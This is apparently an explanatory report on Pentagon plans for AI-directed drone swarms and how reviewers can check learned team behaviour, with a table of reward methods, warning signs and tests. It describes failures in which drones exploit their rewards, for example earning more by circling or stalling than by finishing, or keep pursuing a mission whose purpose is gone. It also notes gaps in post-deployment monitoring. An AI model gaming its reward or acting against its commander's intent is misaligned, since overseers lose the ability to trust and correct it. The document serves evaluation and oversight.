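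US officials describe the future role of people in different ways. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine approved in April 2026. The doctrine envisions AI initiating actions while humans monitor them, and suggests that future wars may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Both statements can be accurate, because the doctrine's new chapter is about the future, but they describe very different levels of delegation.

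The public evidence best supports delegation to swarms when humans designate the targets, the coordination rules are readable, and limits are enforced separately from any reward. Neither side has published field results on learned team behaviour to support its case. A successful strike by a rule-based swarm does not show whether a trained team would keep to its commander's purpose. According to Jacobs, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz considers military AI necessary for the US to remain competitive, but also stresses how hard it is to verify that models like Scout AI's will behave reliably.

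### What a reviewer should ask

A reviewer first needs to know whether the team's coordination was learned and, if so, from what reward, because the right evidence depends on the method. The label "AI-enabled" isn't enough to establish this, since a drone can use a trained network to recognise tanks and a written rule to decide which one to attack.

| Method | Evidence to request | Warning sign |
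|---|---|---|
| Team reward G | Replays of high-scoring missions for officers who did not write G; reruns without each drone in turn | Officers reject a mission that scored well, or a drone never makes a difference |
| Local reward P | Paired runs in which one drone acts differently, repeated at several stages of training | A drone gains where the team loses, and the losses grow with training |
| Shaped or mixed reward | Every weight, the discount factor, and the total reward for stalling | Waiting or circling earns more than finishing |
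| Difference reward | The default action and the treatment of teammates' reactions | A scout earns more by staying at home than by finding useful targets |
| Value decomposition | The predicted team score next to the actual one | The team repeatedly scores less than predicted |
| Written priorities or rules | The rule that applies when a drone loses sight of another | One drone's mistake moves several others |
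| Language-model planner | The plan in a form the commander can check; results for the same order in different words | A change of wording changes the priorities |

These checks find different faults, so passing one doesn't make the others unnecessary. Paired runs compare a drone's reward with G, so they would miss a mistake in G itself, such as favoring one drone at a site the commander wanted two drones to watch. Officers reviewing replays can catch that mistake, but only if they judge the mission by its purpose before seeing the score.

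Every team also needs tests in which the original plan stops making sense. Testers could disable one drone visibly and then another silently, since the survivors need different information in each case. They could send a new order to only half the team. They could also remove the reason for the mission, such as by turning the convoy back, and see whether the drones leave or ask for instructions. A team that efficiently continues the original task fails this last test, even though a success rate based on that task would count it as a success.

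The results should include how often each failure happens and how much the team loses when it does. In the half-delivered order example, the team loses 6 if only A receives the order and 10 if only B does, so a designer who can protect only one radio link should protect A's. If the same failure could send a drone into a forbidden area, the reviewer should ask for control software that blocks this, because a low average loss would not make the failure acceptable.

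Approval before fielding does not settle how a team of agents will behave later, and it is uncertain whether some current US military AI projects will be monitored after deployment. For a report in October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The ten projects were a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage.

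The number of systems to monitor is likely to grow. According to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), the Pentagon plans to bring its scattered drone programmes under a new Autonomous Warfare Command, with an initial capability by 1 October 2027. Reviewers will need logs that record which order each drone had received, which teammates it could detect, and what it did next. Without the first two, an investigator who finds two drones at one site can't tell whether a bad reward or a lost message led them both there.
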